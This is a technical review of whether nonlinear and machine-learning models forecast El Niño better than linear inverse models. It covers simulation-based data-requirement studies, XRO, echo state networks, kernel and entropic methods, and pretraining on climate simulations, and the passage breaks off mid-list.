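Researchers need a much longer record than the observed one to find out whether a network can learn predictable nonlinearity, and from how much data. Schloer and colleagues used 2,000 simulated years from CESM2, a climate model, with greenhouse gases held at pre-industrial levels. They trained their models on the first 1,500 years, used the next 300 to choose settings, and tested the forecasts on the last 200.

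They summarised each month's maps of the tropical Pacific with 20 numbers for sea surface temperature and 10 for sea level. From these they built three main forecasting models:

- The linear benchmark was a cyclostationary LIM, which has a separate matrix for each calendar month.
- The full network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one month at a time and carries information forward in an internal memory.
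- In the hybrid, the LIM made the forecast and an LSTM learned to correct its errors.

The linear benchmark was strong. Schloer and colleagues started with a stationary linear inverse model (LIM) that used only temperature, then added seasonality and sea level, and each addition clearly improved the forecasts.

The hybrid's forecast at each lead time is

hybrid forecast = LIM forecast + network's correction

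The LIM produces 16 forecasts, each with different random noise. The network receives these forecasts month by month and learns to correct them from the difference between the forecasts and what happened in the simulation. Its training score rewards forecasts that are close to the outcome and have a realistic spread. The network can also adjust its internal memory differently for each calendar month.

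Correcting errors should need less data than learning everything from scratch. Suppose the true relation is 0.6x + 0.1x², and the LIM has already found the 0.6x. Suppose also that regularisation or early stopping lets a network learn only half of any pattern it has to find. At x = 2, the forecasts are:

| Model | What it has learned | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LIM | 0.6x | 1.2 |
| Full network | 0.3x + 0.05x² | 0.8 |
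| Hybrid | 0.6x + 0.05x² | 1.4 |
| Truth | 0.6x + 0.1x² | 1.6 |

Shrinking a full network's predictions moves them towards the long-term average, whereas shrinking a hybrid's correction moves its forecast towards the LIM's. When records are short, the correction may be trained on errors that are too small, because a LIM's errors are smaller on its training years than on new ones. A forecaster can reduce this risk by fitting the LIM to some years and training the correction on its errors in others.

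### How many years does the network need?

Schloer and colleagues trained the models on random subsets of 50 to 1,500 years and compared their 12-month forecasts of the Niño4 index, the temperature anomaly in the western-central Pacific. They used Niño4 because CESM2 places the strongest ENSO variability too far west, but they report similar results for Niño3.4.

| Training data | Anomaly correlation at 12 months |
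|---|---|
| 50–100 years | LIM and hybrid above 0.5, full network below 0.4 |
| About 300 years | Full network level with the LIM and hybrid |
| More than 500 years | Full network and hybrid both ahead of the LIM |

With as much data as the real record has, the full network did much worse than the LIM, even though the simulation contained nonlinear patterns to learn. The amount of data the network needed to match the LIM also depended on the score. It matched the LIM's correlation with about 300 years of data, but its squared-error and probability scores were worse than the LIM's with less than 500 years.

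The hybrid's advantage over the LIM in short records is less clear. According to the paper's summary, the hybrid is more skilful with about 100 years of data, but according to its description of the learning curve, the hybrid overtakes the LIM only beyond 500 years, at least for the 12-month correlation. It is safer to conclude that the correction did little harm when data were scarce and helped when they were plentiful.

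The real break-even point may require even more years of data, because the models' settings were chosen using 300 years in addition to the training years. Even a network trained on 50 years had settings chosen with far more data than any real forecaster has.

A simple formula shows how much the answer depends on the strength of the nonlinearity. Suppose the LIM's squared error includes a fixed amount D because it misses the nonlinear pattern, and that estimation adds a/n to the LIM's error and a larger amount, b/n, to the network's, after n years of training. If the network can eventually learn the whole pattern, it draws level when

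n = (b − a)/D

D is proportional to the square of the nonlinear effect. If the break-even point is 300 years, halving the effect would raise it to 1,200 years, and doubling the effect would lower it to 75.

### Is the extra skill really nonlinear?

A network can beat a LIM without learning anything nonlinear, for example by finding a linear signal that the LIM missed. Schloer and colleagues checked for this by comparing warm and cold events that began from roughly opposite conditions. They used the LIM to find the April pattern that grows most over 12 months, then selected the test cases that most resembled either this pattern or its opposite.

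They then averaged the outcomes a year later, separately for the warm and cold cases. Suppose that at one place the warm cases average +1.5°C and the cold cases −1.0°C. The difference, 2.5°C, mostly reflects the linear response. The sum, +0.5°C, would be zero if the two averages were mirror images. When x changes sign, a linear term ax does too, so it cancels in the sum, but a squared term bx² keeps its sign and remains.

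In the simulation, the warm-plus-cold map showed stronger warm events in the central and eastern Pacific and stronger cold events in the west. The full network and the hybrid both predicted this pattern. The LIM predicted almost none of it, apart from small differences that probably arose because the warm and cold starting conditions were not exact opposites. The warm-minus-cold maps were very similar for all three models, so the networks apparently found little extra linear skill. The warm-plus-cold results are strong evidence that at least some of the asymmetry in CESM2 is predictable, because state-dependent noise alone would not make the average outcomes from opposite starts asymmetric in this way.

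The test is imperfect because a cubed term changes sign with x, so it would appear in the warm-minus-cold map together with the linear response. A further check would be to train a linear correction on the LIM's errors and see how much of the improvement remains.

With all 1,500 training years, the hybrid was significantly better than the LIM at leads beyond about six months. Its largest gains were in the western tropical Pacific at leads of about 9 to 18 months. For winter the improvement peaked at 15 and 18 months, and for spring at 12 months. The western Pacific has the warmest water in the basin, and the atmosphere above it responds most nonlinearly to further warming. For one simulated El Niño, both models predicted the warming a year ahead, but the hybrid came closer to its true strength.

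The LIM was still useful for judging which forecasts to trust. For each lead, Schloer and colleagues compared the 10% of starting states that most resembled the LIM's fastest-growing pattern with the 10% that least resembled it. All three models were much more accurate when started from the first group, including the full network, which does not use the LIM. A forecaster can make this comparison when issuing the forecast. The nonlinear correction mostly improved the details of events that were already identifiable as predictable with the linear model.

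### From a simulation to the real Pacific

CESM2 is only one climate model, and its biases could move the break-even point in either direction. Its ENSO skewness is unrealistically small, according to *Supplementary Material*. A network might need fewer years of data than in the simulation if the real Pacific has stronger predictable nonlinearity, but more realistic skewness would not help the network if the missing skewness comes from state-dependent noise. CESM2 also has too much temperature variability in the western Pacific, where the hybrid improved most, so the improvement there may be unrealistically large.

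The simulation also has no greenhouse warming, and Schloer and colleagues removed its small temperature drift. In the real Pacific, older years may be a poorer guide to the present climate, and their measurements are less accurate. The comparison covers only one family of networks, the LSTM and a version that takes whole maps as input. The map version did slightly better at 12 months with the full training data, so compressing the maps to 30 numbers reduced accuracy only slightly. A network with more physical constraints might learn from fewer years of data.

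Short records also make the asymmetry hard to measure. In *Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models*, Palma, Verjans and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model (a network that generates examples resembling its training data) on months simulated by the non-Gaussian LIM. They compared the skewness map of the network's output with the map from a much longer simulation. With 720 months of training data, about the length of the observed record they used, the correlation between the maps ranged from 0.65 to 0.94, depending on which 60 years the network received. The training data's own skewness maps had correlations of 0.67 to 0.90 with the long simulation's map, so most of the uncertainty came from the short record, not the network. The range narrowed to about 0.1 only with about 5,000 months of training data, or more than 400 years. When Palma and colleagues removed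 the strongest events from the training data, the network could not generate events that strong.

Their test measured how well the network reproduced the range of possible ocean states, not how well it forecast them, so it doesn't give a second estimate of the break-even point. But the result agrees with Wittenberg's 2009 suggestion, cited by Schloer and colleagues, that capturing the full variety of ENSO events might take about 500 years.

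## Do flexible models trained only on observations forecast El Niño better?

In Schloer and colleagues' simulation, a full network needed about 300 years of data to match a good linear model. Several groups have nonetheless trained flexible models on observations alone, using 30 to 130 years of data, and some report useful El Niño forecasts well over a year ahead. Many of these models also use inputs that the linear benchmarks lack, such as the state of other oceans or the past year of temperatures, so better forecasts could come from the extra inputs, from nonlinearity, or from both.

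### XRO, a regression with a few curved terms

XRO, the extended nonlinear recharge oscillator, is nearly linear, which makes it a good place to look for the effect of nonlinearity. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable El Niño predictability from climate mode interactions*, describe the ocean each month with ten numbers. These are the Niño3.4 index T, the heat content h (measured by the depth of the 20°C level along the equator), and eight temperature indices for other regions: two in the Pacific away from the equator, three in the Indian Ocean and three in the Atlantic. With X for the whole list, the model is

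dX/dt = LX + N(X) + noise

The matrix L works as in a linear inverse model (LIM), and N(X) contains only three nonlinear terms. Two of them, b₁T² and b₂Th, are in the equation for T. The third is the square of the Indian Ocean Dipole index, a temperature difference between the western and eastern Indian Ocean, and is in the equation for that index.

Each coefficient varies smoothly over the year:

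b(t) = β₀ + β₁ cos ωt + β₂ sin ωt + β₃ cos 2ωt + β₄ sin 2ωt

where t is in months and ω = 2π/12. Each coefficient therefore takes five numbers to describe. The equation for T has ten linear terms and two nonlinear ones, or 60 numbers. The whole model has 515, and only 15 of them belong to nonlinear terms. A seasonal LIM with a separate 10 × 10 matrix for each calendar month would need 1,200.

T² and Th are engineered predictors, so Zhao and colleagues can still fit XRO by ordinary linear regression, with each index's change over the next month as the outcome. The model forecasts a year ahead by stepping forward from the present state without noise.

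Fifty years of data give 600 months, or ten for each parameter in the equation for T. The high correlation between successive months of Niño3.4 matters less here because the regression predicts monthly changes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the noise lasts 0.25 to 0.70 months, which implies a correlation of 0.02 to 0.24 between the unexplained parts of successive changes. The nonlinear terms are harder to estimate because T² is large only during a few strong events.

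### What the other oceans add

The other oceans affect the Pacific mainly through the winds, and their temperatures can persist for months. Similarly, when the subtropical North Pacific is warm in spring, changes in the trade winds build up heat along the equator, and Niño3.4 tends to warm six to nine months later.

Zhao and colleagues measured such effects by repeating the forecast with the starting value of one index set to zero and the coefficients unchanged. They estimated that the state of the Indian Ocean Dipole in autumn 1996 added about 0.4°C to Niño3.4 about 15 months later, during the very strong El Niño of 1997–98. XRO could predict the 1986–87 El Niño 18 months ahead with all the indices, but only six months ahead when the other oceans started from their averages.

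These are hindcasts for 1979–2022 from a model fitted to the same years. The correlation with observations stayed above 0.5 at lead times of up to 18 months, and up to 16 months whatever month the forecast started in. Leaving a few years out of the fit at a time shortened this range only to 17 months. To estimate the artificial skill, Zhao and colleagues also fitted XRO to 43 years of one climate simulation and used it to forecast another from the same climate model. This lowered the correlation by less than 0.1 compared with forecasting the years used in the fit. But near the 0.5 threshold the correlation falls slowly with lead time, so even a small loss can shorten the useful range by several months.

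In a stricter test, Zhao and colleagues fitted XRO to data from 1950–1999 and forecast 2002–2022. At leads beyond nine months, XRO beat the average of the dynamical models in IRI's forecast archive. It also did about as well as a much larger neural network trained on climate simulations. The comparison with the archive slightly favors XRO, because Zhao and colleagues removed a long-term trend estimated from the whole record, including the test years, which real-time forecasters could not do.

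In the same test, a version of XRO that has just T and h was only about as good as the average statistical model in the archive, even though it keeps the seasonal cycle and the nonlinear ENSO terms. Full XRO also beat this version in tests on 1950–1970 and 1972–1992. Most of XRO's advantage over ordinary statistical models therefore seems to come from the other oceans.

### Removing XRO's nonlinear terms

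Zhao and colleagues tested the nonlinear terms by removing them and refitting the linear ones. They conclude that the two ENSO terms are critically important for forecast skill, especially for an event's peak strength and the rapid change from El Niño to La Niña. The Indian Ocean term made almost no difference. They show the loss of skill in curves and maps but do not quantify it.

The result makes physical sense, because a model that treats warm and cold events as mirror images tends to predict strong El Niños that are too weak and end too slowly. Han and colleagues' coefficients also indicated the cooling after a strong El Niño.

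But this comparison again covers 1979–2022, the years used for fitting. The squared term depends heavily on a few very strong El Niños, such as those of 1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16, and the model is tested on those same events. This could inflate its measured skill, even though ten extra numbers in a regression on more than 500 months would normally produce little artificial skill. Repeating the removal with a model fitted to 1950–1999 and tested on later years would be much more convincing.

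### A linear model that reaches 15 months

If XRO's long range depended on its nonlinear terms, a linear model with similar information should perform much worse. The Wyrtki-CSLIM, a seasonal LIM published in 2026, is such a model. It is named after Klaus Wyrtki, the oceanographer who, according to the University of Hawaiʻi (2026), first showed that sea level can reveal heat building up in the tropical Pacific.

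The model combines two kinds of ocean memory. Sea level in the equatorial Pacific represents stored heat, and large-scale patterns of sea surface temperature around the world represent the slow influence of other oceans. According to US CLIVAR's *Simple ocean-based model shows El Niño forecast skill*, the model's hindcasts over six decades were useful up to 15 months ahead. They were about as good as XRO's and better than those of the LIM now used operationally.

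Zhao, Jin and Malte Stuecker, who helped to build XRO, also worked on the Wyrtki-CSLIM, so there is little reason to suspect the comparison used a badly fitted XRO. But it is not a perfect test of nonlinearity, because the models also use different predictors. The linear model uses sea level instead of the depth of the 20°C level, and global patterns instead of eight regional averages. If these predictors are better, they could make up for the missing nonlinear terms. Despite their similar correlations, the models could also differ in the predicted strength of large events, for which Zhao and colleagues found the nonlinear terms most useful.

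The result shows that a model without any nonlinear terms can forecast El Niño well over a year ahead. This model is also a much harder benchmark for flexible models to beat than older LIMs were. UHSLC, the university's sea level centre, publishes the code, so other groups can refit the model and test it on years they choose.

### Echo state networks

An echo state network turns a few predictors into thousands of nonlinear combinations and then fits a linear regression to them. Each combination comes from a unit in a "reservoir" whose internal weights are random and stay fixed. If X is the list of predictors and r the list of unit values, then each month

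new r = (1 − α)r + α tanh(AX + Br) + noise

where A and B are the random weight matrices, and tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The leak rate α controls the memory. With α = 0.2, a unit directly keeps 0.8⁶ = 26% of its value from six months earlier, and the connections in B can preserve more.

Because tanh flattens as its input grows, the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. An input of 0.5 alone gives tanh(0.5) = 0.46. Two such inputs together give tanh(1.0) = 0.76, less than the sum of their separate effects, 0.92. A deep echo state network feeds the values from one reservoir into another, which can combine them again.

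*Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses two reservoirs, with 20,000 and 12,000 units. The inputs are the ten XRO indices and four seasonal waves. Ridge regression estimates only the output weights, but each index has 32,000 of them, and the training data cover just 504 months (1958–1999). With the ridge penalty, each forecast is equivalent to a weighted sum over the 504 training months, much as in a kernel method.

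Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 2002–2023 and recorded how long the correlation stayed above 0.5:

| Model | Predictors | Useful range |
|---|---|---|
| XRO | Ten indices | 13 months |
| Single-reservoir network | Ten indices | 13 months |
| Deep network | Ten indices | 16 months |

When fitted and tested on the same recent decades, XRO and the single-reservoir network had a forecast range of 18 months, and the deep network had a range of 20. The often-quoted figure of 16–20 months for the deep network therefore combines a result of 16 months on new years with one of 20 months on the years used for training.

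Forecast skill depended heavily on which inputs the models received. A single-reservoir network given only Niño3.4 rapidly lost skill after three months, even on its own training years. When heat content was removed from the ten indices, long-range skill collapsed for both XRO and the deep network. Skill rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues added indices from other regions to Niño3.4 and heat content, and the subtropical North Pacific gave the most consistent improvement.

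The improvement from 13 to 16 months is better evidence that flexibility helps, since XRO and the deep network use the same indices. The network does have some extra information, because its units retain traces of earlier months while XRO starts only from the present values. But the single-reservoir network has this memory too, and it did no better than XRO. The second reservoir may capture more complicated interactions, as Zhang and colleagues argue, or it may provide a longer memory. A ridge regression on the past year of the ten indices would help separate these explanations.

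In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues kept XRO's linear coefficients fixed and added products of Niño3.4 and heat content with the indices from other regions, using a method that discards weak terms. At leads of about 8 to 19 months, the correlation then fell more slowly than in standard XRO. This is the clearest evidence from the observed record that nonlinear links between oceans improve long forecasts, because both models have the same predictors and linear part. However, the extra terms were estimated from only 23 years and tested on nearly the same years as the network, so this result is not independent of the network's.

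When Zhang and colleagues left out 24 years at a time, the deep network's useful range varied from 11 to 18 months, so the choice of years can make a bigger difference than the three-month gain. The network also has many settings, including the size, leak rate and connection strength of each reservoir, and the gain is a fair estimate only if the test years were not used to choose them. In Panahi and Bracco's comparison, a deep echo state network did no better than XRO with the same regions as inputs.

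Zhang and colleagues estimate that ENSO is predictable for about 30 months. They slightly changed each model's starting state and measured how long the new forecast took to drift away from the original, which was 22 months for XRO and 34 for the deep network. This measures a model's stability, not its accuracy. If a model always predicted the long-term average, its forecasts would never drift apart, even though they would have no skill.

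### Kernel analog forecasting

Kernel analog forecasting applies a kernel method to the search for past conditions that resemble the present. Wang, Slawinska and Giannakis (2019), in *Extended-range statistical ENSO prediction through operator-theoretic techniques for nonlinear dynamics*, compared 12-month sequences of sea surface temperature maps from the Indian and Pacific Oceans. They based the similarity of two sequences on

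exp(−d²/ε)

where d is the distance between them and ε sets how quickly similarity fades. With ε = 1, sequences at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 have similarities of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02. (The full method also adjusts the distances to favour slow changes and rescales the similarities.)

The similarities between all pairs of training months form a matrix, whose leading eigenvectors describe the main ways similar months group together. A linear regression then predicts Niño3.4 from a limited number of these eigenvectors, which reduces overfitting. With unlimited data from an unchanging climate, the method would converge on the forecast with the lowest squared error possible from its predictors. This convergence result does not establish how close the method gets with 128 years of data.

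Wang and colleagues trained the kernel model on 1870–1997 and tested it on 1998–2017. Its forecasts stayed useful three to four months further ahead than a LIM's. The gain varied a lot between decades. In 1998–2007, the kernel model's correlation stayed above 0.5 up to at least 14 months ahead, compared with six for the LIM. In 2008–2017, it stayed above 0.5 up to nine months ahead, compared with six to seven for the LIM. The kernel model also did much better across the spring barrier. For summer forecasts made six months ahead, its correlation was 0.5–0.6, while the LIM's fell to 0.3 or less.

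However, the LIM was a weak benchmark because it used the same coefficients all year and only the current temperature map, while the kernel method used maps from the past 12 months. Wang and colleagues report that this history contributed significantly to the kernel method's skill at leads beyond two months.

A history of surface temperature can reveal the heat content, and extracting it need not require a nonlinear model. Take the two-variable system used earlier to show how an anomaly can grow:

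new T = 0.8T + 0.4H

new H = 0.9H − 0.1T

If a forecaster knows only T, but for two successive months, the first equation gives the missing H. Substituting it into the equations leaves

next T = 1.7 × (T this month) − 0.76 × (T last month)

With T at 0.20°C last month and 0.56°C this month, the forecast is 0.80°C, the same as the full system gives. A forecast from this month's T alone would miss most of this growth. Real data contain noise, so a regression would need more months and would recover heat content less precisely, but it could still use the history of T. Without a comparison to such a regression, we can't tell how much of the three- to four-month gain came from the kernel.

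### The entropic classifier

In *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase*, Groom, Bassetti and colleagues (2025) give a flexible model even more information but far fewer cases. They predict whether Niño3.4 will be above 0.5°C, below −0.5°C or in between, up to 24 months ahead. Their training sets contain 350 to 520 months from 1981 onwards, with 406 features per month. Most of the features summarise the past 12 months of global sea surface temperature, the change of temperature with depth in the tropical and subtropical Pacific, and the winds over the tropical Pacific.

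The classifier sorts past months into clusters and gives each cluster its own probabilities of El Niño, neutral conditions and La Niña. A new month receives the probabilities of the cluster it falls into. Training chooses the clusters and the weight of each feature together, by minimising

weighted distance of months from their cluster centres + ε₁ × classification error − ε₂ × entropy of the weights

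Entropy is highest when all the features have equal weight, so the last term keeps the model from relying too heavily on a few. If the clusters are held fixed and e is a feature's average squared distance, its best weight is proportional to exp(−e/ε₂). For three features with e = 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 and ε₂ = 0.03, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The method can handle so many features because it gives little weight to those that don't fit the clusters.

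Groom and colleagues train separate models for each target season and lead time, which leaves only about 100 cases for each. They set aside a random 20% to choose the settings, repeat this 50 times, and combine the 50 models. In many cases, the best model made no error on the months set aside. This probably reflects the random split, although they take it as a sign that the method generalises well. Each target season supplies three neighbouring months a year, so about 96% of the months set aside have a neighbour from the same season in the training data. This makes overfitting harder to detect, but it does not put future data into the final forecasts.

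They tested the method on forecasts starting in 2012–2022, recalculating the averages, trends and features for each year using only earlier data. The benchmark was IRI's combination of many dynamical and statistical models, issued in real time. One score, the ranked probability score, penalises a forecast more for putting probability further from the outcome. It sums the squared errors in the probability of "La Niña" and of "La Niña or neutral". If a forecast gives La Niña 10%, neutral 30% and El Niño 60%, and El Niño occurs, the score is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. Forecasting the long-term frequencies of 25%, 46% and 29% would score 0.57, so the example forecast's error is 70% lower.

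By this measure, the classifier beat the IRI combination at leads of nine months or more, but none of the differences was statistically significant. It beat the long-term frequencies at leads of up to 22 months, though significantly only up to nine months. On another score, which measures how well the forecasts rank El Niño, neutral and La Niña cases, the IRI combination did better at leads of two to six months.

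Even these results are probably too favourable. Groom and colleagues weighted the 50 models for each forecast using a second classifier, which predicted which models would be right. They trained this classifier on all 158,400 models in the hindcasts, each labelled by whether its forecast had been correct. The weights for the test years therefore depended partly on the outcomes of those same years, which a forecaster in 2012 could not have known.

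Groom and colleagues tuned the second classifier with random cross-validation, which puts closely related models in both the training and validation sets. All the models for one start date and lead share the same outcome, and models for neighbouring dates have nearly the same one. The headline result that the method predicted the El Niño of 2015–16 two years ahead is therefore weak evidence of real-time skill. Groom and colleagues point out that the second classifier takes only properties of the models as input, not the climate data, and that IRI's forecasts are also statistically corrected, but the unweighted forecasts, which they publish as supporting material, are a better guide to real-time skill.

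The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because no linear classifier was given the 406 features. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty would be a natural benchmark. The same problem affects the comparison with another flexible model trained only on observations, a convolutional network by Patil and colleagues that IRI added to its set of models in 2025. At 24 months, the entropic classifier ranked El Niño cases slightly better, scoring 0.72 against 0.69, but the two groups used different test years.

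### New information or nonlinearity?

The comparisons differ mainly in how similar the rival's inputs were:

| Flexible model | Test years | Rival | Reported gain | Did the rival have the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel analog | 1998–2017 | Stationary LIM | 3–4 months | No, it had only the latest map |
| Entropic classifier | 2012–2022 | IRI combination | Not statistically clear | No |
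| Single-reservoir network | 2002–2023 | XRO | None | Same indices, without their history |
| Deep network | 2002–2023 | XRO | 3 months | Same indices, without their history |

Most of the improvement over older statistical models comes from better information. Adding information about other oceans moves the nonlinear recharge oscillator from average to among the best models. Heat content is essential to both XRO and the deep network. A linear model that uses heat content and information about other oceans forecasts El Niño up to 15 months ahead, compared with 13 for XRO, but it was tested on different years from the models in the table, so this doesn't show that it outperforms XRO.

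The best estimate of what extra flexibility adds is the deep network's three extra months of useful range, but this is uncertain because Panahi and Bracco found no such gain. The gain may also be smaller than it sounds. If the correlation falls by 0.02 a month near the 0.5 threshold, three more months of useful range mean a correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.50 at the same lead. With properly damped forecasts, this would reduce the squared error from 75% of climatology's to 69%, an improvement of about 8%. That would be worth having, but a test on about 20 years of data could easily fail to detect it or show it by chance.

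### Do linear models fade at long leads?

Supporters of flexible models can reasonably object that most of these comparisons average over all leads or concentrate on the first year, while nonlinearity should matter most at longer leads. Wang and colleagues argue that linear models have limited skill beyond six months because ENSO is strongly nonlinear, particularly when an event begins. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, XRO and the deep network performed similarly at short leads and differed only beyond about ten months. Schloer and colleagues' hybrid model also improved on a LIM mainly beyond six months, although it was trained on 1,500 simulated years.

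Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a linear model multiplies an anomaly by 0.95 each month, while the true rule also adds a small curved term, 0.02T². Starting from +2°C and ignoring noise, the forecasts are:

| Months ahead | 1 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 1.90°C | 1.47°C | 1.08°C |
| With the curved term | 1.98°C | 1.87°C | 1.72°C |

The difference is 0.08°C after a month, which would be hard to see in the data, but it grows to 0.64°C after a year. A model that looks adequate one month ahead can therefore be wrong at longer lead times.

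An estimation error grows in the same way. If the true rule is linear and the 0.02 arose by chance in the training record, the curved forecast will be 0.64°C too warm after a year. A real nonlinear effect could help most at long leads, but a false one also does the most damage there. Random weather has also had the most time to obscure the difference.

The claim that linear models lose skill after six months is out of date, because it is based on LIMs that left out heat content, seasonality and other oceans. It is still plausible that nonlinear terms improve forecasts beyond about ten months. A fair test would give the Wyrtki-CSLIM and a flexible model the same sea level and temperature patterns, with the same months of history, and compare their forecasts at leads of 10 to 18 months. It should also score how well each model predicts the strength of large events, because correlation can miss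 errors in strength.

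## Can simulated data or pretraining get round the short record?

A flexible model trained on observations has only a few dozen independent seasons to learn from. Some researchers train it on thousands of years of climate simulations and then adjust it to the observed record. Others train it to forecast the next few hours of weather, for which a few decades supply tens of thousands of examples, and then run it forward for a whole season. A third option is to start from a model already trained on other data.

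### What is a simulated year worth?

A climate model can simulate as many years as needed, so simulated data almost remove the error from a small sample. But they add bias, because the simulated Pacific doesn't behave quite like the real one.

Take a forecast with a single slope to estimate. With n independent seasons, a predictor variance of 1 and a noise variance of σ², least squares gives an expected squared error in the slope of about σ²/n. A very long simulation gives a slope that is wrong by a fixed amount b. A forecaster can mix the two:

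slope = α × (slope from observations) + (1 − α) × (slope from simulation)

The expected squared error is then α²σ²/n + (1 − α)²b², which is smallest when

α = b²/(b² + σ²/n)

With 40 seasons and σ² = 1, this gives:

| Error in the simulated slope (b) | Squared error, observations only | Squared error, simulation only | Squared error, best mixture | Weight on observations (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
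| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 78% |

However long the simulation runs, it provides only as much information as σ²/b² real seasons, which is 400, 100 or 11 in the three rows. The best mixture adds this to the information from the 40 real seasons. In practice nobody knows b, so the forecaster has to choose α using the same short record.

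Simulated data can help a flexible model more than a linear one because the flexible model has more to estimate. But the flexible model can also learn the simulation's errors in more detail.

### Networks trained on simulated El Niños

Ham, Kim and Luo made this approach popular in 2019 with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across a map to detect local patterns. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts*. The network took maps of sea surface temperature and heat content for three consecutive months and forecast the three-month average of Niño3.4 up to 23 months ahead. Ham and colleagues first trained it on historical simulations from 21 climate models. They then continued training it on a reconstruction of the real ocean for 1871–1973, which is called fine-tuning, and tested it on 1984–2017.

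*Spatiotemporal neural network with attention mechanism for El Niño forecasts* reports that its network's correlation stayed at 0.5 or more up to 14 months ahead. Gan and colleagues report that it did better than earlier mainstream methods. But linear models have since improved. The Wyrtki-CSLIM has reached 15 months without simulated data, though on different years. Zhao and colleagues also found that XRO, fitted only to observations, did about as well as a much larger network trained on simulations.

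Gan and colleagues found that the 2019 network also had a fault. Many of its units had inputs so large that they fell on the flat part of the unit's S-shaped function, where the output almost stops responding to changes in the input. For tanh, a small change in the input has only 1% as much effect on the output near 3 as it does near 0. Rescaling these units' inputs improved the forecasts.

Gan and colleagues then measured which inputs most affected the repaired network's forecasts. These were inputs that good linear models also use. At short leads, the network relied on recent surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific. At longer leads, heat content and inputs from the Indian and Atlantic Oceans became more important.

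Later networks forecast more than one index. *Tropical basin interactions reduce spring predictability barrier of ENSO* introduces GL-Geoformer, a transformer (a network that learns which parts of its input to combine) that forecasts the ocean and atmosphere of the whole tropics. *Data-driven Seasonal Climate Predictions via Variational Inference* (2025) uses a transformer trained on climate simulations to forecast maps of seasonal anomalies in all four seasons.

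The type of network may matter less than the amount of data. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) compared three types of network on data from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified dynamical model of ENSO. The differences between them were much smaller than the effects of lead time and the amount of training data. With 10,000 years of data, all three explained more than 95% of the variance ten months ahead. No model has come close to that in the real Pacific, so the result is better evidence of how predictable the simulation is than of how well anyone can forecast El Niño.

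### When pretraining hurts

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting*, trained one version of a network only on observed sea temperatures from 1940–1999 and pretrained another on simulations from a large set of climate models. In tests on 2000–2023, the version without simulated data gave useful forecasts up to 14 months ahead, compared with seven for the pretrained version. The researchers attribute the difference to biases in the climate models, which the network had to unlearn.

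Xu and colleagues also report a useful range of 26 months for a pretrained version, but that figure is for 1980–2021. They attribute the shorter range in later years to changes in ENSO and to the limited realism of the training data. A drop this large could also occur if the training data included some of the earlier years. The 14-month result is a better guide, because its test years came after the training data. It is close to the 13 months that Zhang and colleagues found for XRO with a similar split of years.

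In a more controlled experiment, Palma and colleagues found that pretraining did no harm at the length of the real record, but brought little benefit. As in their tests described earlier, a non-Gaussian LIM stood in for the "real" Pacific. They pretrained their diffusion model on similar data imitating 30 climate models, then fine-tuned it on short pieces of the "real" record. The table shows the correlation between its skewness map and the true one:

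| Training | 60 months of "real" data | 720 months of "real" data |
|---|---|---|
| "Real" data only | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining only | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Pretraining improved the network's results when it had five years of data, but not when it had 60. With 60 years, pretraining mainly shortened training and made results more consistent between runs.

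Palma and colleagues also treated one of the climate models as the "real" Pacific and pretrained the network separately on two groups of other models. The El Niño–La Niña asymmetry had the same sign as the target's in the first group and the opposite sign in the second. Fine-tuning lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.82 with the first group and raised it from 0.17 to 0.79 with the second. It therefore removed most of the harm from the bad simulations, but also some of the benefit of the good ones. These experiments did not test forecasts, so they do not directly contradict Xu and colleagues.

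### Winter rainfall in the western United States

A 2021 project partly funded by the California Department of Water Resources trained rainfall forecasting models on 40 simulations of 1920–2005 from one climate model, a total of 3,440 simulated years. The forecasting models were a random forest, a related tree method and two kinds of neural network. The researchers tested them on observations from 1980–2020 without further training.

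The models had to predict which of four rainfall patterns would occur: wet everywhere, dry everywhere, or one of two contrasts between north and south. The predictors were the main patterns of sea temperature, wind and pressure in the preceding months.

For November to January, three of the four models were right 40–50% of the time. For January to March, the random forest and one of the networks were right more than half the time. These results beat both random guessing and always forecasting the most common pattern, and were competitive with the dynamical models. But with 41 winters, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. A test this short cannot reliably rank models that differ by less than about 15 points.

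Merging the patterns into two categories, a wet or a dry Southwest, raised several models' accuracy for January to March to 70–80%. Accuracy for November to January reached 60–70%, but random guessing was about as accurate. The random forest almost never forecast the wet-everywhere pattern, which occurred in 15–18% of seasons. In early 2016, all the machine-learning models failed in a similar way. The random forest forecast a wet south and a dry north because of El Niño, but the opposite happened.

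The researchers did not train a linear classifier on the same simulated winters. One would have been a strong benchmark, because the random forest's most important predictor was the main pattern of tropical Pacific temperature, which a regression can use just as easily. Linear models can be trained on climate simulations too, as DelSole and Banerjee had already done with regularised regressions in 2017.

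### Simulation as a prior, observations as a correction

A Bayesian forecaster can use simulations to form a prior belief, then update it with the short record. The mixed slope above is a simple example, in which b² is the uncertainty of the prior and σ²/n is that of the data.

Chen, Gilani and Harlim (2021), in *A Bayesian Machine Learning Algorithm for Predicting ENSO*, apply the idea to a neural network. Their prior is a small model of eastern Pacific temperature T, western Pacific heat content H and wind bursts τ:

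dT/dt = −d₁T + ωH + a₁τ + noise

dH/dt = −d₂H − ωT + a₂τ + noise

dτ/dt = −d₃τ + s(T) × noise

where s(T) makes the wind bursts stronger when the ocean is warm. They simulated about 575 years of weekly data and trained the network in small steps:

1. Use the simulated data to propose a small change to the weights.
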